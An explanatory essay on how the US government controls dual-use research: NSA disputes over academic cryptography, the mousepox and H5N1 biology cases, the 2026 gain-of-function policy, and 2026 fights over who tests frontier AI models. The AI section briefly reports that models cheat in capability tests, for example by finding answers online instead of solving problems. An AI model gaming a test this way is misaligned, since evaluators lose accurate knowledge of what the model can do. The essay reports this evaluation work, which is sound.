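The researchers also defended scientific freedom, arguing that under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, the government could hardly stop people from discussing mathematics they had worked out themselves. Hellman thought control would also fail in practice, because researchers would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper.

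Inman was right about who was buying encryption in 1977, but Hellman correctly predicted who would soon need it. Neither man was impartial. Hellman later said with regret that once he realised he would never have a bigger effect on society, he stopped asking what was right and followed his ego.

### Why the NSA could not explain itself

Before the dispute began, Hellman had asked NSA staff which research areas he should avoid so that he could stay out of trouble. They would not tell him, because a list of sensitive topics would have shown where American codes were weak or which foreign codes the NSA could break. As a result, a scientist who was willing to cooperate could not find out which topics to avoid.

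Inman had the same difficulty in public in January 1979, when he gave the first public speech by a director of the NSA and warned that uncontrolled publication was dangerous. As evidence of what could be lost, he said only that the agency must "at least occasionally enjoy some cryptanalytic successes", meaning that it sometimes broke codes. He also could not say that the RSA method had been an official secret before researchers at MIT found it. Listeners had no way to check his warning, and they knew that the NSA would benefit if they believed it.

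A quarrel over a different code had already damaged the NSA's credibility. The National Bureau of Standards, a civil laboratory, wanted a standard code for government computers and asked the NSA for help. IBM supplied the design, and the NSA pressed it to shorten the key from 64 binary digits to 48. They compromised on 56. Each digit doubles the number of possible keys, so removing eight left an attacker with 1/256 as many to try. The bureau published the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977, and academics accused the NSA of weakening it and perhaps of building in a secret way to read messages.

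In his 1979 speech Inman called the charge of tampering "totally false". Johnson's history shows that this was misleading, at least about the key. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) concludes that some of the NSA's other changes seem to have protected DES against a kind of attack that few outsiders knew about. The NSA could not defend those changes without describing the attack, so critics treated them as suspicious too.

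Inman first tried to solve the problem through legislation. Some of his own officials wanted to do nothing, because a public argument might prompt other countries to buy better code machines. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could suppress sensitive research for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. The bill had little chance of passing, because President Carter had just given the Commerce Department responsibility for codes that protected unclassified commercial information, and both Congress and the White House wanted fewer Pentagon limits on trade.

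Admiral Inman had more success with persuasion, though not at first. He met a hostile group of professors at Berkeley, and they made no progress for an hour. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked the professors to suppose that Inman was telling the truth and to say what they would do about it. They started to discuss compromises and wanted an intermediary whom both sides could trust.

### The row over Adleman's grant

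In September 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested that the NSA set up its own small programme of unclassified grants, so that each agency could support different topics. No such programme existed when Inman wrote to the NSF in July and August 1980 about grant applications from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing their results would probably seriously harm national security, and proposed that both men ask the NSA for money instead.

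The National Research Council describes a larger offer, under which the NSA would have taken over all funding of unclassified cryptography research and could have reviewed every proposal to see whether the work should be kept secret. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified. Opinions differ on how far this was a power struggle between the two agencies. The White House eventually decided that both would fund cryptography research.

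The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 with a new condition. If he produced anything that might need classification, he had to tell the NSF at once, show it the work before publication and wait up to 60 days for a decision. When the NSF proposed similar terms for Rivest, MIT objected that they conflicted with its policy and were unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. The NSF and MIT agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, about 13 months after Inman's letter.

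The NSF resisted NSA control and kept funding open research, but it cooperated with the agency by making sure that worrying results would reach someone who could classify them. The arrangement still depended on researchers to notice worrying results, and an executive order that President Reagan signed in 1982 also left that first judgement to them.

### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, served as the intermediary. In 1980, with NSF money, it set up a study group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. Hellman and Davida were members.

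The group considered the compulsory prepublication review that the NSA wanted, in which authors would have to let the agency read their papers before they published them. The group rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances, so the NSA again could not explain its reasons and they could not tell whether secrecy was necessary.

Instead, the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return them promptly and explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could also ignore the result. Hellman voted in favour. Only Davida voted against, arguing that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge of real code systems and that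 a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

The NSF's own advisers on mathematics and computing also disliked the scheme, calling it a "direct and serious threat" to the NSF's mission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*. They wanted scientists to inform the NSA of their results without asking for its approval. The NSA could then take legal action if it thought publication was too dangerous. It would have received the same papers under either plan, but the advisers' plan would have required it to justify any restriction.

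Voluntary review began in 1981. When Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers and had security concerns about two. In both cases it reached an agreement that satisfied everyone. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through a voluntary system, and it disliked reviewing papers that journals were already considering.

Forty-six papers are too few to show that this fear was groundless. Even if 6% of cryptography papers were blockbusters, a run of 46 without one would happen about once in 17 tries (0.94⁴⁶ ≈ 0.058). The field published just under 100 papers a year, so 6% would mean nearly six blockbusters annually. Great discoveries are rare, so the true rate was surely much lower, but the review didn't prove it. The count would also miss the researchers most likely to refuse a review.

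Johnson found that reviewers requested very few changes, most of them easy to make. The NSA even helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application. The National Research Council found no lasting harm to academic research and reported in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both could be right, because a voluntary procedure can remain officially in effect after most people have stopped using it.

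The NSA also started its own unclassified grants, with a first award in fiscal year 1982. Hellman was among the first to apply.

### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

Wallerstein's account of the dispute was an appendix to the National Academy of Sciences' wider 1982 report on science and secrecy, which found little leakage to the Soviet Union through universities. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored the report, and Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired its panel. The panel concluded that trying to gain security through secrecy would slow science and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security. It recommended limits on using contract terms to control scientific information.

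Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the cryptographers' arrangement. Few sciences have all the advantages that cryptography had. Only a few dozen people worked on open cryptography, and most of them knew one another. The NSA understood the subject as well as they did and used it every day, and troublesome papers were rare.

In September 1985, Reagan issued *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (NSDD-189), a directive that followed from the Corson report. It made classification the only way to restrict federally funded fundamental research, unless a statute provided another. A condition like the 60-day wait in Adleman's grant would be hard to reconcile with this rule, but voluntary review could continue because authors were free to refuse it.

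The exception for statutes mattered in cryptography because arms-export law also covered technical data about codes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its covering memorandum left the administration a loophole.

The Defense Department has accepted the directive for its own research. *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research* (Aftergood, 2010) describes a memo in which Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, repeated that classification was the only appropriate control. Carter also told officials not to run unclassified basic research in ways that would bring it under export controls.

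The directive still stands in 2026, but American concern about China has put it under pressure. In March, Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) called it "still-current" but warned universities to expect more conditions on their grants. The NSF is adding some of these conditions itself. According to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026), it plans to bar the lead researchers on its grants from holding posts with, or taking research money from, listed foreign organisations, including many Chinese companies and some Chinese universities. McKenzie's *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026) reported that by December the NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals, but research groups still thought the remaining limits on foreign partnerships could discourage useful work.

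These rules govern whom scientists work with, not what they publish. But the directive protects the "conduct" of unclassified research as well as its reporting, so opponents could argue that the rules conflict with it.

### Whether the NSA's fears came true

The NSA's attempts to control research did not keep strong codes inside the United States. Johnson cites a 1994 study that counted 1,952 DES products from 33 countries, despite limits on American exports. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that adoption was much slower than he had expected, that less foreign traffic became unreadable than the NSA had predicted, and that the harm was smaller than he had feared. Hellman added that people who use strong codes often make mistakes that an intelligence agency can exploit.

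Inman's testimony is valuable because he admitted that his own warning had been too strong. But it is one man's memory, and the figures that would confirm it are secret. It also applies best to the first few decades. Web browsers and messaging apps now encrypt most traffic automatically, so users no longer have to choose a code or manage a key, and many of the mistakes Hellman described have become less common. The NSA may have correctly predicted that publication would eventually reduce the intelligence it could collect, but expected this to happen too soon.

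The benefits are easier to see. Public-key cryptography protects card payments, software updates and private messages, and by 2014 RSA secured most encrypted internet traffic. The government also gained, because the NSA adopted the mathematics behind RSA for the STU-III, a secure telephone for American officials.

The NSA kept resisting the spread of strong encryption for years, but focused on products and standards instead of academic papers. In 1993 the White House proposed a standard for encrypted telephones that used a secret NSA code and let the authorities recover the keys. The Commerce Department adopted it as a voluntary standard the next year, although nearly all the written comments opposed it. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reported that the NSA and the FBI were still publicly arguing for limits on the strength of exported encryption. The NSA came to support looser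 export rules before the end of the decade, according to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

Inman changed his mind too. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have been more interested in how quickly the new codes could protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. He gave the example of the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design, which he blamed partly on weak encryption outside the government.

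## Pathogen research funded by civil health and science agencies

Civil agencies pay for most research on viruses and bacteria, and much of the expertise is in the universities and institutes they fund. The US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (2026), describes itself as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. In the cryptography dispute, by contrast, the NSA knew at least as much about codes as the professors whose papers it wanted to read.

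Biologists normally publish their results because doctors and vaccine makers elsewhere need them. Reagan's 1985 directive stops American officials from restricting most of this work unless they classify it. Protection against a biological attack depends largely on vaccines, drugs and disease monitoring, which civil health agencies mostly provide. A defence ministry that kept a finding secret would therefore withhold it from many of the people who could respond to an attack.

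The danger of an experiment may also become clear only after it is over. A biologist trying to improve a vaccine may discover how to make one ineffective, whereas the scientists who directed uranium enrichment in 1943 knew that it was for a bomb. Officials call such biology "dual use research of concern", meaning useful work whose results someone could misuse to cause harm. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) trace the phrase to a 2004 National Research Council report, but say that most people ignored the issue until a row over bird flu several years later.

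### The mousepox experiment

Around 2000, Ron Jackson of CSIRO, the Australian government's science agency, and Ian Ramshaw of the Australian National University were trying to develop a vaccine to control mice by making them infertile. The vaccine would cause the animals' immune systems to attack their own eggs. The mousepox virus, which does not affect humans, would carry the vaccine, and the researchers altered the virus to provoke a stronger immune response.

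The altered virus instead shut down the part of the immune system that fights viral infections. Nowak's January 2001 *New Scientist* article, *Killer virus*, reported that the virus killed every animal within nine days, although mice of that type usually have only mild symptoms. A vaccine that should have protected susceptible mice worked in only half of them. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, which, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, killed more people in the twentieth century than all wars combined.

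The result surprised the researchers, but they had raised the possibility themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, their proposal said a lethal virus might emerge but called this unlikely because earlier test mice had resisted mousepox. Two committees read the proposal, one at CSIRO and one that advised the government on genetic work. Jackson recalled that neither raised any issue beyond routine containment. The CSIRO committee's job was to consider risks to people and the environment, and neither committee seems to have asked what a hostile reader could learn from the work. Jackson also said that four earlier papers had already described a similar effect in a related virus.

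Once they had the result, the researchers consulted Australia's Department of Defence before submitting it for publication. Nowak does not record what the department advised, only that the researchers decided to publish after considerable thought. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the head of CSIRO separately approached the Australian government, which did not object to publication because it found no breach of the treaty that bans biological weapons. That was a narrow test, since research can comply with the treaty and still help someone who intends to break it. But *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* gives a second reason for the government's view, which is that a published paper would warn other laboratories that might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger.

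Security experts were alarmed, but they did not agree that the researchers should have kept quiet. Ken Alibek, once a senior official in the Soviet germ-weapons programme, thought the work showed how someone might make smallpox deadlier. Donald Henderson, an American smallpox expert, saw no reason to suppress the paper when the researchers consulted him. He told Nowak that open journals regularly published what amounted to blueprints for more harmful microbes, and that he did not know how to deal with this. Jackson wanted to warn the public and other scientists. Seamark wrote on the team's behalf in *Cutting edge* that "we chose total disclosure".

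The paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. It got much of its attention by accident, because Ramshaw had mentioned it to *New Scientist* before publication, during an interview about something else. Interest revived that autumn, when someone mailed anthrax to American senators and journalists. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died, according to *Dual-use decision making*.

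CSIRO stopped giving interviews about the mousepox work and later ended the research before it was finished. No civil agency in this case withheld anything from its military, but CSIRO's experience would not encourage another agency to be so open. The benefit went to other people. CIDRAP's *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* describes a team in St Louis that used the published result, with NIH money, to look for treatments that would work against an altered smallpox virus. (CIDRAP is a centre for infectious disease research at the University of Minnesota.)

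### Bird flu and the advisory board

The bird flu H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed many of those it does infect. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, found that altered forms of the virus could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Their work could help health agencies judge which wild viruses might start a pandemic, but it could also help someone make such a virus.

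On 12 October 2011, couriers began delivering the two manuscripts to the homes or offices of eight members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts who advise the government. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the members had to protect the contents and destroy them after the review. The experiments were already over, so the board could no longer suggest a safer design and could advise only on what other people should read.

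In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish both papers without certain details, which only selected scientists would receive. It worried that someone might use the details to do harm. It also feared that publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely (Butler and Ledford, 2012).

The plan was to send the details only to selected scientists, but no system existed for choosing them or delivering the details. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* lists American and Dutch limits on exporting sensitive information among the obstacles. A version restricted to approved readers would probably have lost the American export exemption for open research. This left the board to choose between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing of use.

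The researchers revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. This time it voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant flu papers?*

CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* gives some of the board's reasons. The board had heard new evidence, and it thought countries had to share information freely to prepare for a flu pandemic together. It also considered a new government policy on reviewing risky research, announced on 29 March. The policy gave the board some reason to hope that reviewers would see future projects earlier, though it could not make these two papers safer.

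The board's vote was advisory. According to a press statement by the NSABB (2012), its recommendations went to the director of NIH and the secretary of health. The health department would then consult the rest of the government, presumably including the defence and intelligence bodies. On 20 April the director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the secretary agreed to full publication, as Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*. The decision came 191 days after the delivery of the first packages, more than six times the 30 days that officials have to decide whether to classify a result.

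### From the 2012 rules to the 2026 ban

The March 2012 policy was the first of several. A 2014 policy gave universities and other research institutions a formal role in the reviews, and 2017 guidance covered germs that might cause a pandemic. The government combined and extended these rules in 2024.

Imperiale and Casadevall found that over a decade the debate had shifted from biosecurity (keeping dangerous knowledge and material from people who would misuse them) to biosafety (preventing accidents). They also thought that the label "dual use research of concern" had failed to mark out clearly the research that needed extra scrutiny. Besides the safety officer's question of whether a virus could escape from a laboratory, a defence official would want to know what an enemy could do with the published result.

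The 2024 policy never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to start on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that makes a germ or toxin more harmful, for example by helping it spread or evade a vaccine.

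The administration argued that the earlier rules lacked enforcement and central oversight. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) added that a laboratory accident had probably caused COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about this, and some think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to produce new rules. They approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Earlier rules applied to a limited list of germs. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the main change is that the new policy can apply to any germ or toxin, depending on what the research might do.

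The policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. "Potential" cases, in which a dangerous outcome is possible but not the aim or a substantial risk, can still get money if they pass a review:

| Stage | Who checks | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the application | The lead researcher, with a committee of at least five experts at the institution | State in writing whether the project could be dangerous and, if so, weigh its risks and benefits |
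| While the agency considers the application | The funding agency | Check the researcher's statement and look for risks that the applicants missed |
| Before the agency funds a potential case | A single independent review board for the whole government | Make a recommendation, normally within 90 days |
| During the research | The lead researcher and the institution's committee | Watch for new risks, stop work if they appear and tell the agency |

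If work turns out to be of the banned kind, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that fail to do so can lose their grants and their eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The board can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare their projects harmless.

The agencies had until mid-October to set up the review board, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. The policy is inconsistent about when the agencies must publish detailed guidance, giving them 120 days in one place and 180 in another. Research that an agency has already suspended stays suspended until the agency has finished its guidance and the review system is running.

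### Whether defence bodies have a seat

The review board must include people with expertise in national security, law enforcement and biodefence, but the policy does not reserve seats for the Defense Department or the intelligence services. It gives them only "an opportunity to share information" that might help the board assess a project. For example, an intelligence officer could warn the board that a hostile group was interested in a certain virus, but would not necessarily have a vote on whether to fund the work.

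The arrangement gives a civil review security knowledge that neither Australian committee seems to have had. It does much less to get civil findings to defence bodies. The board must publish an annual report on its recommendations, and funding agencies must send yearly reports to the president's national security adviser, among others. But a researcher's 24-hour report of a dangerous surprise goes to the institution and the funding agency. The policy does not require the agency to warn a defence body, although the agency could telephone the Defense Department the same day, and a result that seems to need classification would go up the usual route.

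Universities also have to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. Few of their staff have security clearances, so they have much the same difficulty knowing what to withhold as Hellman did when the NSA would not tell him which topics to avoid.

The defence side has some influence. After consulting the national security adviser and the White House science office, an agency head can ask for a review within 30 days if a project is critical to national security and its potential benefits exceed its risks. The director of national intelligence helps draw up the list of foreign institutions and people barred from federally funded work abroad. The policy covers every federal agency that funds biology, so on its face it also limits the Defense Department's own grants.

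### What early screening catches and what it costs

Reviewers can catch a dangerous project early if the danger lies in its purpose. The bird flu teams were studying whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, so a security specialist who read their plans could have seen the problem before anyone altered a virus. Such a review might have led to a safer experiment or none at all, and the board would not have had to choose between publishing the work and censoring it.

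The mousepox study would be harder to catch, even now. Under the 2026 policy, a project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". It excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely, which is close to how the Australian researchers described theirs. A specialist who knew the four earlier papers might have disagreed with the researchers, but a general committee probably would not have. The duty to stop and report would have applied once the mice died. This duty seems the more useful safeguard against surprises, although it depends on researchers recognising what they have found.

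The best evidence on the downsides of early screening comes from the projects the government has already stopped. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some projects may have attracted attention because they involved drug resistance, which the policy lists as a dangerous outcome. The pause also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with a germ.

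When dangerous proposals are rare, a high share of the proposals that reviewers flag are likely to be harmless. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous, and reviewers catch nine of them but also flag 1% of the harmless ones. They flag about 109 proposals, of which about 100, or 92%, are harmless. If each of these harmless proposals waited 90 days for the board, the delays would total about 25 years of research time. That might be justified if the screening prevented even one serious accident, but nobody has good figures for how many it prevents.

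The policy's vague wording makes false alarms more likely. It bans work that could have "significant negative societal consequences", but under a footnote, reviewers must weigh these consequences against the benefits for new medicines. Two careful committees could therefore reach different decisions about the same vaccine study. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general.

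The older rules allowed at least some disease monitoring to continue. Under the 2014 policy, a University of Wisconsin-Madison committee reviewed a bird flu paper, *Highly Pathogenic H5 Influenza Viruses Isolated between 2016 and 2017 in Vietnamese Live Bird Markets*, and decided it was not research of concern. The new definition would not normally cover collecting wild viruses either. Laboratory studies of what a mutation does are harder cases, because monitoring teams use them to learn which changes to look for, but the work may also involve making a virus more dangerous.

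The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does allow work on essential medicines and vaccines against biological weapons. The amount of useful research it stops will depend on how the board treats borderline cases.

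The policy also does not bind companies that take no federal money, although the government encourages them to follow similar procedures and a working group is considering wider controls. Purely computational design of germs is mostly exempt too, though the government separately tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Universities that take federal life-science money must report risky projects that other sponsors pay for, but the ban does not stop those projects.

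Some scientists would rather make the work safer than forbid it. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology wants more money for secure laboratories and training. After the mousepox result, Gary Nabel of NIH suggested that researchers building vaccines use only viruses that cannot reproduce. Either step would make an accident less likely, but reviewers would still have to decide what to do when a safe experiment produced a dangerous result.

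## Who tests advanced AI models for the US government

The 2026 policy on risky biology mostly does not cover AI models. Companies build the most capable models, and the US government learns what they can do mainly by asking to test them. CAISI, a small civil centre in the Commerce Department, runs tests under agreements with the companies. The NSA wants to know how well a model can hack, because the agency defends military networks and breaks into foreign ones. CISA has to protect civil government networks from attackers who use such models. In 2026 officials argued for months over who should be in charge, and at different times CISA and parts of the NSA lacked access to a model they had good reason to want.

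### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its developer releases it, starts with an agreement between the company and the testers. No federal law requires American companies to sign one. The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the Commerce Department access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reports and did not cover other leading companies. CAISI later renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

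The company then supplies the model, often with weakened or missing safeguards, because an attacker might steal it or trick it out of refusing.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main risks to test for. To measure hacking, testers might put the model on a closed network, give it a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it can break in. The result depends heavily on how many attempts they allow. A model that succeeds 5% of the time looks harmless after one try, but over 20 independent tries the chance of at least one success is

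1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%, and a hacker may need only one.

For biology and chemistry, testers can compare people who use the model with similar people who don't. If 25% of the first group and 10% of the second completed a difficult laboratory task, the "uplift" from the model would be 15 percentage points. According to NIST, CAISI's draft guidance on measuring uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The centre has also studied how models cheat in tests, for example by finding the answer online instead of solving the problem, which makes them look more capable than they are.

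The company receives the results so that it can fix the problems testers found. Specialists elsewhere in the government can also take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI runs. When the Commerce Department launched it in November 2024, its members included the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce gives civil testers a regular way to tell defence bodies what they have found, and lets defence bodies suggest what to look for. The group does not publish its discussions, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

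CAISI has done 40-odd evaluations, but its list of publications includes reports on only a handful of named models, several of them Chinese.

The centre does all this work on $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and became CAISSI in 2026, with the second S standing for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most accounts of the year's events call it CAISI.

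### Who had Mythos Preview in April

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to more than 40 companies and organisations, most of which used it to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April, the NSA had the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA did not have it. The NSA's access was surprising because the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The company had refused to relax its limits on certain military uses of its models. An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department had moved in February to cut Anthropic off and to make its suppliers do the same.

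An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do. CISA therefore knew of the danger in general terms, but it could not use the model to find and fix flaws in the networks it protects before someone else found them.

Nobody has publicly explained why CISA did not get access. Anthropic chose the first users. The White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials negotiating wider access for civil agencies, and the talks were continuing in late April, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. CISA may also have been too stretched to push for access. It had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and Trump had proposed cutting up to $707 million more from its budget, about 70 times CAISI's annual funding. A source told Axios that Trump associated CISA with a former director who had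 called the 2020 election exceptionally secure (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

Of the cases involving AI, this comes closest to a civil agency having something that a security agency lacked. But the model belonged to Anthropic, so CAISI presumably could not give anyone else access to it. CAISI could have shared its test results with CISA, and there is no evidence that it withheld them.

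The White House also slowed the model's spread by opposing Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article in an AI newsletter. It was worried about national security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. CISA had other options, though, since OpenAI was offering government offices a rival model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

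### The quarrel between Commerce and the intelligence agencies

In early May, officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of any AI model that federal, state or local governments used, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On 5 May, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Within days the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters found an error message there on 11 May, and neither the department nor the White House would explain it (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but did not know why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that The Washington Post attributed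 the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. There are no reports that the agreements themselves lapsed.

By then the dispute had at least three camps, and people involved described it to the Post as a "knife fight". Cairncross's office wanted a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Commerce Department officials wanted to keep testing where it was. A third group, close to the industry, thought almost any government vetting would slow American companies down.

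CAISI was in a poor position to fight. In April it had hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, as director, but he was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (The Next Web, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of NIST has also run the centre.

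Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have settled some of this, but he cancelled the signing at the last minute, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web says the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, gives a different account. It compares the draft clause by clause with the version Trump later signed, and finds that only the signed version required anyone to consult the secretary of commerce about the testing scheme. BGR's account is probably more reliable because of that detailed comparison, and if it is right, Commerce gained a little from the delay.

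### What Executive Order 14409 says

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3, on testing, required the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) to set up a scheme within 60 days. They had to consult several White House officials and the secretary of commerce (through the director of NIST). The order does not mention CAISI.

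The scheme has four parts:

| What happens | Who decides | What a company can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies build classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Nothing, as it has no part in this |
| The government works out whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | To submit the model |
| The government gets access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" do | The company | To give access |
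| The company and the government choose those trusted partners | Both together | To take part |

The order requires the NSA's director to consult about the threshold with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce officials about the threshold, though they can comment on how the tests work.

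The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the company shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. The cancelled draft had allowed up to 90 days. BGR reported that some people in the industry wanted 14. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the change from 90 to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying a release.

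The order forbids officials from interpreting the section as authorizing compulsory licensing. However, *Breaking Defense's Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes an objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Koopman is right that a company cannot see or contest the test behind the label. But the NSA can hardly test a model it cannot access, so a developer that stays out of the programme would probably avoid the label until it releases the model.

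There are good reasons to keep such a test secret. Companies could train their models on a published test, deliberately or by accident, until the scores meant little. A foreign government that read it would learn which kinds of attack worry the United States most.

Secrecy makes borderline results harder to trust, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 65 tasks out of 100 and a model completes 60. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone might move the score, is

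√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so the test cannot show which side of the line it is on. With 400 tasks, the range would narrow to between 55% and 65%. A company that knew the number of tasks could argue that a result was too close to call, but a company that doesn't know has to take the NSA's word for it.

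The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at breaking into computers would not count as a covered frontier model. That leaves chemical and biological dangers to CAISI's voluntary agreements.

### Who gained and lost access in June

In a national security memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to work closely with companies and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Four days later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as part of a fight over how much of the testing the public could see.

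The pause seems to have been partial or temporary. After the June order, NIST posted assessments of two Chinese models (GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3), joint work with the British institute, and advice on handling incidents during AI training. A November ABC News report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. However, none of these releases shows that CAISI was still free to publish its findings on unreleased American models.

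CISA received Mythos Preview around 10 June, about two months after Anthropic announced it. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) had just reported that officials were considering having CISA use the model to scan other agencies' networks for flaws. Those agencies' technology chiefs were frustrated that the national cyber director's office had told them so little, and some were asking companies what Mythos could do. A US official said in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the director's office still had not set clear rules for using the model after CISA received it.

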